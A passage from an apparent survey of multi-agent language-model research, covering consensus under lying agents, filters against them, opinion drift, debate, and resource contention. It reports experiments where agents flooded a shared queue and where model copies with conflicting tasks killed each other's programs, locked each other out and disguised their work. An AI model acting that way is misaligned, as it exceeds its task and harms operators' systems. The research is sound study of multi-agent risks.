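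Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one liar sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus, but wrong outcomes stayed rare. The liars had to send the same message to everyone, so they were weaker than Byzantine agents in the theorems, but they could still obstruct the vote. Their prompt told them that voting to continue was usually best, and if three or four did so, all eight honest agents had to vote "stop" to reach two thirds.

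An honest agent also has trouble knowing when to stop. Suppose it sees eight agents on 20 and one on 35. The group has finished if the agent on 35 is a liar, but not if it is honest. The honest agents' prompt made this harder because one line required all agents to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line would wait for the liar to give in. Some of the time-outs may therefore come from the instructions rather than an inability to agree.

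### Trimming the numbers first

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The agents did not vote. A run succeeded if all honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds, even if no agent had started with it. Some liars pushed towards 0 and others towards 50.

With 15 honest agents, the $3B+1$ bound allows up to seven liars. Groups with only two liars often failed to reach agreement, and groups with none sometimes failed too. More rounds did not help. With six liars, none of 30 trials ended in agreement, although some lasted 30 rounds.

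Anand and Pappas then had a program remove the $B$ lowest and $B$ highest proposals before each agent read the rest. Agreement rose to about 100%.

The theorem guarantees only that some rule works when there are enough honest agents, so the failures without trimming do not contradict it. A prompted language model is one particular rule, which may be a bad one. The theorem does not guarantee the success with trimming either, because in the proof agents average the remaining numbers by a fixed formula, whereas a language model can be given three numbers near 20 and still output 40.

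Trimming helped even in a test where all 15 agents were honest. The program removed the six highest and six lowest proposals, and agreement rose from 60% to 100%. This left each agent with only two or three numbers from the middle of the range. Because every agent received proposals from all the others, these short lists were nearly the same, so the trimming itself accounted for much of the agreement.

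The liars in this experiment were easy to defeat because they didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the extreme values it removes. The filter kept working even with more than seven liars, when the worst possible liars could have broken it. Anand and Pappas point out that a liar who proposes numbers inside the honest range could get past the filter.

### Trimming written answers

Written answers can't be ordered from lowest to highest as numbers can, so in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have each agent score its neighbours' answers for correctness. The agent then drops up to a set number of the answers that score below its own and uses the rest to revise its answer. A lying agent cannot raise its score by claiming to be confident, as it can in methods that rely on agents' self-reported confidence.

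The experiment used groups of seven agents, with four stronger models, two weaker ones and a liar that claimed full confidence. GPT-5 was the stronger model and GPT-4o the weaker one, and every agent received messages from all the others. On 30 common-sense questions, average accuracy with the filter was 69.5% both before and after the discussion. With a method that trusted reported confidence, it fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. The filter depends on the agents' ability to recognise a bad answer.

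In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) instead filtered answers by meaning, using a model that turns each text into a point in space. Honest agents explained the same verdict so differently that many false explanations were closer to the honest ones than the honest ones were to each other. About 90% of the subtlest attacks got through the filter. A stricter answer format made filtering possible by bringing the honest texts about twenty times closer together without moving the attacks.

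Their own protocol also had a flaw that no filter on meaning would have caught. Eight honest agents split 5 to 3, and two liars joined the smaller side to tie the vote at 5 to 5. The published tie-break rule then chose that side, so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed the problem.

### Waiting for a majority to last

In a classical consensus protocol, an agent that accepts a value in the final vote cannot take it back. Any two majorities share at least one agent, so a second majority cannot later choose something else. But language models can change their answers while they are still discussing a problem. In the earlier example from Ruan and colleagues, the majority for 17 lasted only one round because one model found its mistake after reading the argument for 13.

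Their protocol, Aegean, works in rounds:

1. A leader sends the problem to all agents and collects answers from a majority.
2. It sends these answers, with their reasoning, back to everyone.
3. Each agent writes a revised answer, and the leader again collects a majority.
4. The leader commits to an answer once enough agents have given it for enough rounds in a row. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

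By default, three agents count as having agreed when two of them give the same answer in two consecutive rounds. If the majority answer changes from 17 to 13, the count of rounds restarts at one. The leader doesn't wait for slow agents once the others have reached agreement. If the leader crashes, the remaining agents elect a new one, but the protocol doesn't protect against agents that lie.

On school mathematics problems, committing to the first majority gave 85% accuracy. Waiting for a second round raised this to about 98%, and a third or fourth round took longer without improving accuracy. On olympiad problems with five models, accuracy reached about 43% when three had to agree, and requiring four or five did not improve it. Compared with discussions that ran to a fixed limit and waited for every model, Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster, used less text, and stayed within 2.5 percentage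 points of their accuracy.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that the quality of committed answers never falls. The proof assumes that an agent that reads several solutions always writes one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test shows that this assumption is too strong. DeepSeek-R1 answered 70% of competition mathematics problems correctly. Reading its solutions raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 3% to 54.4%, but under the assumption it should have reached at least 70%. Llama therefore got at least 15% of the problems wrong despite being given a correct solution.

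Two stable rounds are therefore evidence, but not a guarantee, that an agreement will last. The perfectly rational agents described earlier could repeat the same number four times and then change it. The experiments measured speed and accuracy, but not how many committed answers would have changed if the models had kept talking.

### Stronger models and larger groups

Nobody appears to have published results from frontier models playing Berdoz and colleagues' game. The closest experiments use easier or different tasks.

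In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), groups of 4, 8 or 16 honest agents had to choose the same value, 0 or 1, while talking only to their neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 67% of runs. Either value counted as correct, so agents that always answered 0 would have passed without talking. Even so, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 85% of these small cases, but its success rate fell to near zero with 100 agents.

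De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied why size matters. Their agents chose between two meaningless options. At each step one random agent saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again. Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

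$$P(m) = \tfrac12\bigl(1+\tanh(\beta m)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1$, an agent picks the majority option about 60% of the time, which merely preserves the split. With $\beta = 3$ it does so 77% of the time and the majority grows, while with $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 55% and the majority shrinks.

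Reaching full agreement in a reasonable time requires a $\beta$ above roughly $\tfrac12\ln N$, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models $\beta$ fell as the group grew, so there was a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $\beta$ was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

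*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement on newer models by asking single agents how they would respond to lists of opinions, then simulating the groups. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 read even narrow majorities perfectly and showed no size limit. GPT-4o had a limit, but it disappeared when the prompt included a count of each opinion. The model had trouble reading long lists, and a few lines of ordinary code fixed this, as with trimming.

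Itkin's size limits differ from the earlier ones, with GPT-4o's at about 900 instead of 80. Itkin also uses a weaker test, requiring only a lasting majority. DeepSeek passed it at every size, with $\beta$ at about 1.9. That $\beta$ is enough to keep about 97% of a large group on one option, but under De Marzo and colleagues' stricter threshold it would produce full agreement only in groups of up to about 45.

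Agreement is harder when the number also has to be right. In *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each agent held part of the data and all had to submit the correct answer. On the simplest tasks, such as finding the highest number anyone held, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged a 62% success rate across groups of 2 to 100 agents. On the hardest tasks, such as sorting all the data, no group of 50 or more succeeded. The agents exchanged plenty of information but often failed to combine it correctly.

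*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with people on a task much like the pumps. Groups of 2 to 17 players each named a number, and the sum had to hit a hidden target. When players learned how far off the sum was, human groups corrected about 77% of the error per round on average, while LLM groups corrected about 139% and so overshot the target. Some people, including 19% of those in the largest groups, kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players adjusting at once. No LLM agent kept the same number throughout. The study used older models, such as Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.

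### How much a few runs can show

If a group fails with probability $p$ in each run, it gets through $n$ independent runs without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
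| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Berdoz and colleagues used 25 runs for each setting with liars, and Anand and Pappas used 10 or 30. Even if a group succeeded in all 25 runs, its true failure rate could still be 11%, and at that rate it would succeed in ten decisions in a row only 30% of the time.

Small tests are much better at detecting large differences. With four liars and ten trials per condition, Anand and Pappas's agents agreed three times without trimming and ten times with it. If trimming made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Smaller differences are less reliable. With two liars and no trimming, success rates in their batches of ten ranged from 0% to 80%. The rates depended partly on the temperature and the number of rounds, but longer runs did not consistently help.

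More runs under the same conditions would narrow these ranges, but only for those conditions. In both number games, every message arrived on time, all agents acted at the same time, and the liars followed one simple set of instructions. The theorems about Byzantine agents cover every possible lie, including the one that works best against a particular filter. To test a filter against that lie, experimenters would need liars that know the filter and adapt to it.

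## Experiments: where the beliefs of language-model groups end up

In the number games, agents mainly had to choose the same number. When they discuss a claim that is true or false, it also matters which belief they settle on. Averaging agents settle on a weighted average of their first opinions. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested whether language models do the same by measuring how eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters revise an opinion after hearing another one.

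### Measuring an update rule

Each test gave a model a claim, such as that bats are blind, in a conversation that included an earlier confidence estimate presented as the model's own. The next message gave another participant's estimate and asked for an updated figure. Dhayalkar combined seven starting estimates with seven peer estimates, four wordings and 45 claims. In some further tests, the model received no peer estimate and was only asked to reconsider. The tests totaled 73,080 exchanges. To avoid the randomness of sampled answers, Dhayalkar averaged all the possible answers from 00 to 99, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

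If an agent with opinion $x$ hears $y$ and moves to $x'$, the realized weight of the peer's opinion is

$$\lambda = \frac{x'-x}{y-x}.$$

For an agent at 0.5 that hears 0.8:

| New opinion | Realized weight | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Ignored the peer |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | Moved part of the way |
| 0.8 | 1 | Adopted the peer's opinion |
| 0.9 | 4/3 | Overshot |
| 0.4 | −1/3 | Moved away |

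Averaging allows only weights from 0 to 1, so an agent's updated opinion must stay between its old opinion and its peer's. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates landed outside that range. Where the two opinions were at least 0.3 apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer. In real groups of 12 agents, the gap between the highest and lowest opinions grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, which can't happen under averaging. The gap is therefore not a ranking function for these models, and a connected network does not guarantee that they will agree.

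An update outside the range can be correct, as it was when Abigail and Benjamin, both 90% sure about their coin, moved to 94%. The models also changed their opinions when they were only asked to reconsider. If we count only the updates that left the range in the opposite direction to this spontaneous change, the figures fall to between 4% and 38%.

A negative weight also doesn't prove that the peer repelled the agent. Suppose an agent moves from 0.5 to 0.3 regardless of the peer's opinion. Its realized weight is −2/3 if the peer is at 0.8 and +2/3 if the peer is at 0.2. The agent may be returning to what the model believed before the experimenter assigned the agent an opinion of 0.5.

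### How small pushes add up

Dhayalkar calls the change in a pair's average opinion after the two have heard each other "drift". If agents at 0.4 and 0.6 move to 0.52 and 0.56, their average has drifted up by 0.04. If every round raises a group's average belief $m$ by the same amount $b$, then after $T$ rounds

$$m(T) = \min\{1,\; m(0) + Tb\}.$$

If a group's opinion rises by 0.02 each round, it reaches complete certainty after 35 rounds when it starts at 0.3 and after 15 when it starts at 0.7. The starting opinion affects only how long this takes, and the group becomes certain even if the claim is false.

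To see where large groups would end up, Dhayalkar fitted a rule to each model's measurements and simulated 10,000 agents for 30 rounds:

| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Simulated groups on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believed them |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believed them |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | Rejected them |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Believed them in 83% of runs |
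| Gemma-3-4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Believed them in 88% of runs |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | Rejected them |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | Rejected them |
| Mistral-7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | Rejected them |

The evidence from real language models, which these simulations did not use, comes from 640 groups of 12 agents that talked for eight rounds. They discussed only two false claims, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains. Average belief ended at 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.47 for Mistral, 0.35 for Gemma-2 and 0.14 for Llama. This matches the split in the simulations, though Mistral's groups were closer to undecided than to rejecting the claims.

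The drift formula fails for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Their average drift on false claims was slightly negative, yet their groups came to believe such claims. Dhayalkar attributes this to the models' upward drift overall, but simulated agents discussing a false claim used the rule fitted to that claim. A likelier explanation is that drift depends on the group's current opinion. Suppose drift is −0.15 at the three lowest of the seven tested opinions and +0.05 at the other four. The average is then −0.036, but a group that starts at 0.5 still rises to the top of the scale. The averages in the table also cover 15 false claims, while the groups discussed only two.

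Wording also affected the final beliefs of simulated groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents. With the same networks and starting opinions, the groups ended at an average belief of 0.30 when peers sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure.

Committed agents had less influence than averaging would give them. In some simulations, a tenth of the agents always held a belief of 0.95. If the others had moved halfway towards a random neighbour each round, their average would have risen from 0.5 to about 0.85 in 30 rounds. In the simulations, the committed agents moved the whole group's average by at most 0.15. Consensus, which Dhayalkar defined as a standard deviation below 0.12, also became much rarer, but the definition may partly explain this. If the standard deviation includes the committed agents, it would be 0.135 even when everyone else agreed on 0.5, so the group would not count as having reached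 consensus.

### Speed and destination

In the simulations, how well the network was connected explained none of the variation in the final average belief. In the groups of real language models, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In classical consensus theory, connectivity predicts how fast a group agrees. The final belief of averaging agents depends on their influence weights, and if these are equal, every connected network that reaches consensus ends at the same average. Dhayalkar concludes that the theory breaks down, but a weak effect of connectivity on the final belief does not contradict it.

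Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, measured speed and destination separately. Twenty copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash exchanged written statements for 80 rounds on topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. The prompts told each agent how much weight to give its own opinion and its neighbours', and another model scored every statement from "against" to "for". Disagreement shrank exponentially. The number of rounds it took to halve closely followed the prediction for averaging agents,

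$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. (It has nothing to do with the realized weight.) An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a halving time of 6.6 rounds, and 0.7 gives 1.9.

The same theory correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to move in favour of it.

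A small change to the averaging rule reproduces both results. Suppose that in each round every agent averages as before and then receives the same push $b$:

$$x(t+1) = Wx(t) + b\,(1,\dots,1).$$

The push cancels out of every difference between agents, so disagreement still fades at the rate set by the second eigenvalue. But the opinion they share keeps moving by $b$ each round. The two agents from the averaging example, starting at 0.4 and 0.2 with a push of 0.02, behave as follows:

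| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.3025 | 0.0125 |

The agents nearly agree after two rounds, but their shared opinion takes about 37 rounds to reach 1. Without the push toward 1, they would have settled at 0.27. A program that stopped them as soon as they agreed would return about 0.31, which differs from both the average of their initial opinions and the opinion they would eventually settle on.

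Dhayalkar and Yazici and colleagues both found that where a group's beliefs end up depends more on the model and the subject than on averaging. Only Yazici and colleagues compared the speed of convergence with the eigenvalue, and the close match they found may be partly due to their prompts. When the prompts did not state how much weight agents should give their own opinions, the remaining disagreement was twice as large.

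### Did the conversation produce the consensus?

If a model's own tendencies determine where a group of its agents ends up, the agents might have ended up there without talking. To test for this, Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposes starting groups at different average opinions and comparing where they finish. Each group will finish near its own starting point if the agents average their opinions, but all groups will finish in the same place if the agents move to an opinion the model already had.

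The results varied by model and by claim. The table shows how far the final average was from the starting average, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Claim | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About remote work | −0.9 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −28.3 | −26.6 | −6.5 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −46.2 | −46.1 | −18.4 | −0.2 |

On debatable claims, groups of all four models settled near the average of their members' starting beliefs. On the claim that the Earth is flat, belief in Claude and GPT-5.5 groups dropped to near zero wherever it started, while belief in Gemini groups stayed near where it started. By this test, Gemini's consensus is real, in the sense that it came from the conversation, and Claude's is not. Whether a consensus is correct is a separate question, since a Gemini group that starts out convinced that the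 Earth is flat will stay convinced.

These drops could have been an artefact of the scale, which ends at zero. So Yang also used facts with answers in the middle, such as the share of the Earth's surface covered by water, about 71%. Groups of Qwen3.7 Max ended near the same value whether they started at 15 or at 90.

Yang's finding that models average their views on debatable claims seems to contradict the shifts on bitcoin and veganism. The models and topics differed, but the length of the conversations may matter more, since Yang's groups talked for only a few rounds. A shift of a quarter of a point per round would be hard to notice over so few rounds, but it would add up to 20 points over 80.

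Yang also measured each model's "coupling gain", which is how much an agent's answer changes when a neighbour's opinion changes by one point. It ranged from 0.15 for Claude to 0.43 for DeepSeek. A number from an impersonal source had almost the same effect as one from a neighbour, so the gain reflects a response to evidence more than to social influence. Because the gain compares an agent's answers across different neighbours, it leaves out any effect that is the same for all of them. The gain was positive for every model, and in a separate test, no strongly opinionated agent moved away from a hostile neighbour. This suggests that many of the moves away from neighbours in Dhayalkar's data were the models' own drift, though Yang's models were also much more capable, which might explain some of the difference.

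Coupling measured between two agents did not predict what groups would do. In written discussions among six agents, Claude and GPT-5.5, the two models with the lowest gains, came to agree, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents stayed about 60 to 75 points apart. DeepSeek's gain was 0.27 when one neighbour argued in prose but close to zero when a whole group did. An averaging agent could not behave like this, because if one neighbour moves it, several with the same opinion must move it too. Coupling measured with a group was a better predictor. Across 16 models, its correlation with final disagreement was −0.70. Dhayalkar's fitted rules come from exchanges with a single peer who gives only a number, so they may not hold for groups that argue in prose.

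*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compared how seven models talk about 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards an end region that depended on the model rather than the topic. Debates between two different models usually ended between their two regions. The analysis subtracted what was typical of each topic, so the regions largely describe how a model argues rather than which side it takes. The same model could turn against bitcoin and in favour of veganism and still end in its usual region.

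### A theory with fixed weights

The measurements conflict with the assumptions in *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Javed, 2026). The theory assumes that the network never changes, that every link between agents has a fixed weight (positive for support, negative for criticism), and that the randomness in what models write averages out to zero. If the weights were fixed, how a peer phrases an opinion could not matter, and there would be no drift if the randomness averaged out.

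The theory also has problems. Its two equations for how agents update have opposite signs for critical links. Javed argues that a loop with an odd number of critical links makes opinions diverge or oscillate forever. Under the main equation, however, three agents that criticise one another in a ring all approach 0, like the three mutually distrustful agents in Altafini's model. An appendix describes the same decay in another loop. Javed also gives conditions for a network with critics to reach a shared opinion. But under the main equation, an agent with a critical link moves towards 0 even when everyone agrees, so no shared opinion other than 0 can be a fixed point.

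### Why debate may not raise accuracy

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. A majority vote then decides the final answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that under certain conditions the debate does not make the agents more accurate on average.

In their model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the tally. After each round, the agent adds one for every answer it has heard, including its own. Suppose the right answer has $a$ of the $S$ counts, so that the agent is right with probability $p = a/S$. If $n$ agents have the same tally and all hear one another, they can expect $np$ right answers. The expected new probability is therefore

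$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{a+np}{S+n} = \frac{pS+np}{S+n} = p.$$

For example, if five agents each have a tally with 3 of 5 counts for the right answer, on average three of them will answer correctly, which makes each tally 6 out of 10. If all five happen to be right, it becomes 8 out of 10, and if all are wrong, 3 out of 10. Averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, the right answer's share stays at 60%. A quantity whose expected next value is always its present value is called a martingale. A martingale confined between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, so each group's beliefs converge, but across many debates the agents are still right 60% of the time on average.

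A vote before any discussion is more accurate than one after debate. If five agents are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another, a majority is right 68% of the time. If debate then leads all five to the same answer, the group is right at most 60% of the time, because the average agent is no more accurate than before and a vote adds nothing when everyone agrees.

Results from seven benchmarks fit this picture:

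| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts. But the accuracy of Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds, and that of Llama agents rose from 63% to 70% on arithmetic after one round of revision. The martingale is therefore only an approximation of real debate, which can raise or lower accuracy.

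The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears. This can fail in a ring, where an agent may not hear the one member that answered correctly. But if all tallies are the same size, every answer in the ring is counted equally often, so the group's average belief is still not expected to rise. The theorem's assumption that agents only count answers matters more. A model that reads a good argument might recognise it as good, and right answers would then carry more weight than wrong ones.

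### How debate could beat a vote

To test how much recognizing correct answers could help, Choi and colleagues had agents keep any correct answer once they had given it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68%, compared with 50% for ordinary debate, but this method requires the answer key. When agents instead kept answers that matched the previous majority, debate improved on average but did no better than a plain vote.

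In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use confidence in place of the answer key. They trained agents to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take one another's scores into account. Suppose the tally for the right answer is again 3 out of 5, and three of the five new answers are right. If right answers count double, the tally becomes 9 out of 13, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 69%. If wrong answers count double instead, the belief falls to 50%. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected accuracy rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

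They also made the first answers more varied by generating ten and picking the five that differed most. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. In ordinary debates, however, variety in the first answers barely correlated with how much the debate helped (0.07 and 0.02).

With both changes, Qwen scored 61.9% on formal logic, compared with 54.8% for a vote, and Llama scored 35.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 29.0%. But those agents had extra training that the voters lacked. Llama agents that started with varied answers and learned to combine them, but had no training in confidence, scored 35.0% on the same science questions, so adding confidence raised the score by only 0.2 percentage points.

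Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained the checking itself. During training, a model saw two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem, often with different answers, and earned a reward if its next answer was right. In their version of the tally model, an agent that checks arguments adds on average $\delta$ more to the right answer than its present belief would. If everything it adds in a round comes to $C$, then

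$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = p + \frac{\delta}{S+C}.$$

Each round's gain shrinks as the tally $S$ grows. With $S = C = 5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the first three rounds add 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points. The agents also become more alike as the debate continues, which weakens the final vote. Five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent voters. Debates should therefore help most in the first few rounds and may reduce accuracy later. Accuracy followed this pattern on three of the four mathematics tests, rising at first and then falling.

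One round of debate raised the average score of Qwen3-8B agents given the new training from 56.7% to 61.6% across the four tests. The average for agents trained only to solve problems alone fell from 54.2% to 53.6%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, debate added 3.5 points with the new training and 0.1 without it.

Debate can also be reserved for questions where it is likely to help. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) cite a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which agents give more weight to responses that fit the truth, so even one correct first answer can improve the others. In Yoa and Sim's system, one agent answers alone and consults others only when it is unsure. If it is unsure about 30% of questions, at least one of the agents it consults is right half the time, and seeing a right answer raises its chance of being right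 by 20 percentage points, then overall accuracy rises by $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.2$, or 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that consulting agents who are all wrong does no harm. This is doubtful, because in the earlier experiment on shared ledgers, a frontier model that could not check often adopted another agent's wrong answer.

### When each agent knows something different

A vote works well when all agents see the same question and tend towards the right answer, but it fails when the decisive facts are spread across the group. Suppose four agents have to choose between suppliers A and B. All four know the same two advantages of B, and each also knows a different advantage of A. Each agent would vote for B because it sees two points for B and one for A, but together they know four points for A and only two for B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

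Averaging opinions would not help either, because every agent starts out favoring B and an average stays within the range of the initial opinions. To solve the task, the agents have to exchange their facts and then adopt a view outside that range.

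## Experiments: plans, promises and shared resources

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports how groups of four language-model agents handled hidden profiles like the one about the suppliers. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. When the facts were spread across four agents that talked and then voted, groups of Claude Mythos 5 found the right option in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%.

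Groups also perform worse than a single well-informed agent when they have to share resources or carry out plans. Agents in these tasks can undo each other's work as well as give wrong answers.

### Reaching for the same fork

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on the dining philosophers' problem. Each run used five copies of one model and lasted up to 30 steps. In each step, an agent could take its left fork, take its right fork, put down what it held, or wait. An agent with both forks ate and then released them.

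| Model | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns | Meals per step when all act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |

Agents that moved at random had the lowest deadlock rate, although their lead over GPT-5.2 could be chance. However, the benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though any agent could still put its fork down. The GPT, Claude and Grok groups ate about one and a half times as many meals as the random agents.

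Taking turns worked for most models, as it did for the corridor robots. Most of the Claude and Grok groups that failed ran out of time, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. In its failed runs, Claude spent about 36% of its moves waiting.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini, the model that had failed most often, while keeping all agents moving at once:

| Change | Deadlock |
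|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Memory of the last three or five steps | 85% to 90% |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% |
| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% |
| A fixed order for taking forks | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

Only the fixed order guarantees that the five philosophers can never each hold a single fork. Even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left, so philosophers 0 and 1 both try first for the fork between them, and one of them must go without a fork. The guarantee holds only if the agents follow the rule, which a prompt cannot ensure. They seem to have followed it here, since all 20 runs produced the same 0.733 meals per step. The rule doesn't guarantee that everyone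 eats, because the benchmark settles ties in favour of the lower number, so philosopher 1 can lose to philosopher 0 every time. Meals were shared less evenly under this rule than under any other change to the prompt.

The other changes improve the rate. If each agent independently waited half the time, all five would reach for a fork in the first step with probability 1/32, but they could still each end up holding one fork later by picking them up at different steps. The groups that waited also ate slowly, at only 0.275 meals per step.

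One round of messages probably fails because all the agents announce their plans simultaneously, and identical agents can announce identical plans. With more rounds, they can react to what they have heard. Even after three rounds, Gemini agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time. If each agent followed its announced plan independently of the others, all five would do so in about a quarter of the steps. The observed deadlock rate of 0% comes from 20 runs and is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

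Larger tables deadlock less often because a deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten agents than with five. This does not imply that larger groups coordinate better in general.

### Everyone has the same idea

Copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop".

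This is harmless for names but can be ruinous for a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to get their jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no way to talk to one another. The agents soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often helps an agent if the others do not, just as a pump working alone can safely correct the whole error in the tank.

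Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules for using the queue. It expects the result to depend on the model and on what the agents are told, so a forum can at best improve the rate. A limit enforced by the queue itself would be more reliable. If the queue accepted only one request per agent per minute, no agent could flood it, whatever the others did.

Agents can sometimes resolve a conflict without talking. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that had picked the same goal each decided separately who should have it. Across seven models and 8,511 conflicts, how often they agreed depended strongly on the model. Groups finished between 0.28 and 2.76 steps sooner on average than under a fixed rule that favours the lowest-numbered agent, but some runs took longer. The models' judgement gives better assignments on average, but only the fixed rule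 guarantees that agents with the same information make the same decision.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The dining philosophers can all eat eventually, but some sets of instructions can't all be satisfied. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same Python program on a shared server, each into a different language. The copies did not know about each other. Anthropic ran 120 groups per model and observed each group for four hours.

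All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the server and disguised their own work to protect it.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by withdrawal if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Groups of Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

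The stronger models also fought, but their conflicts ended better. In some runs, agents based on Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, first won by force, then reversed what they had done and made peace. An observer who stopped watching after the lockout would have recorded a different final state.

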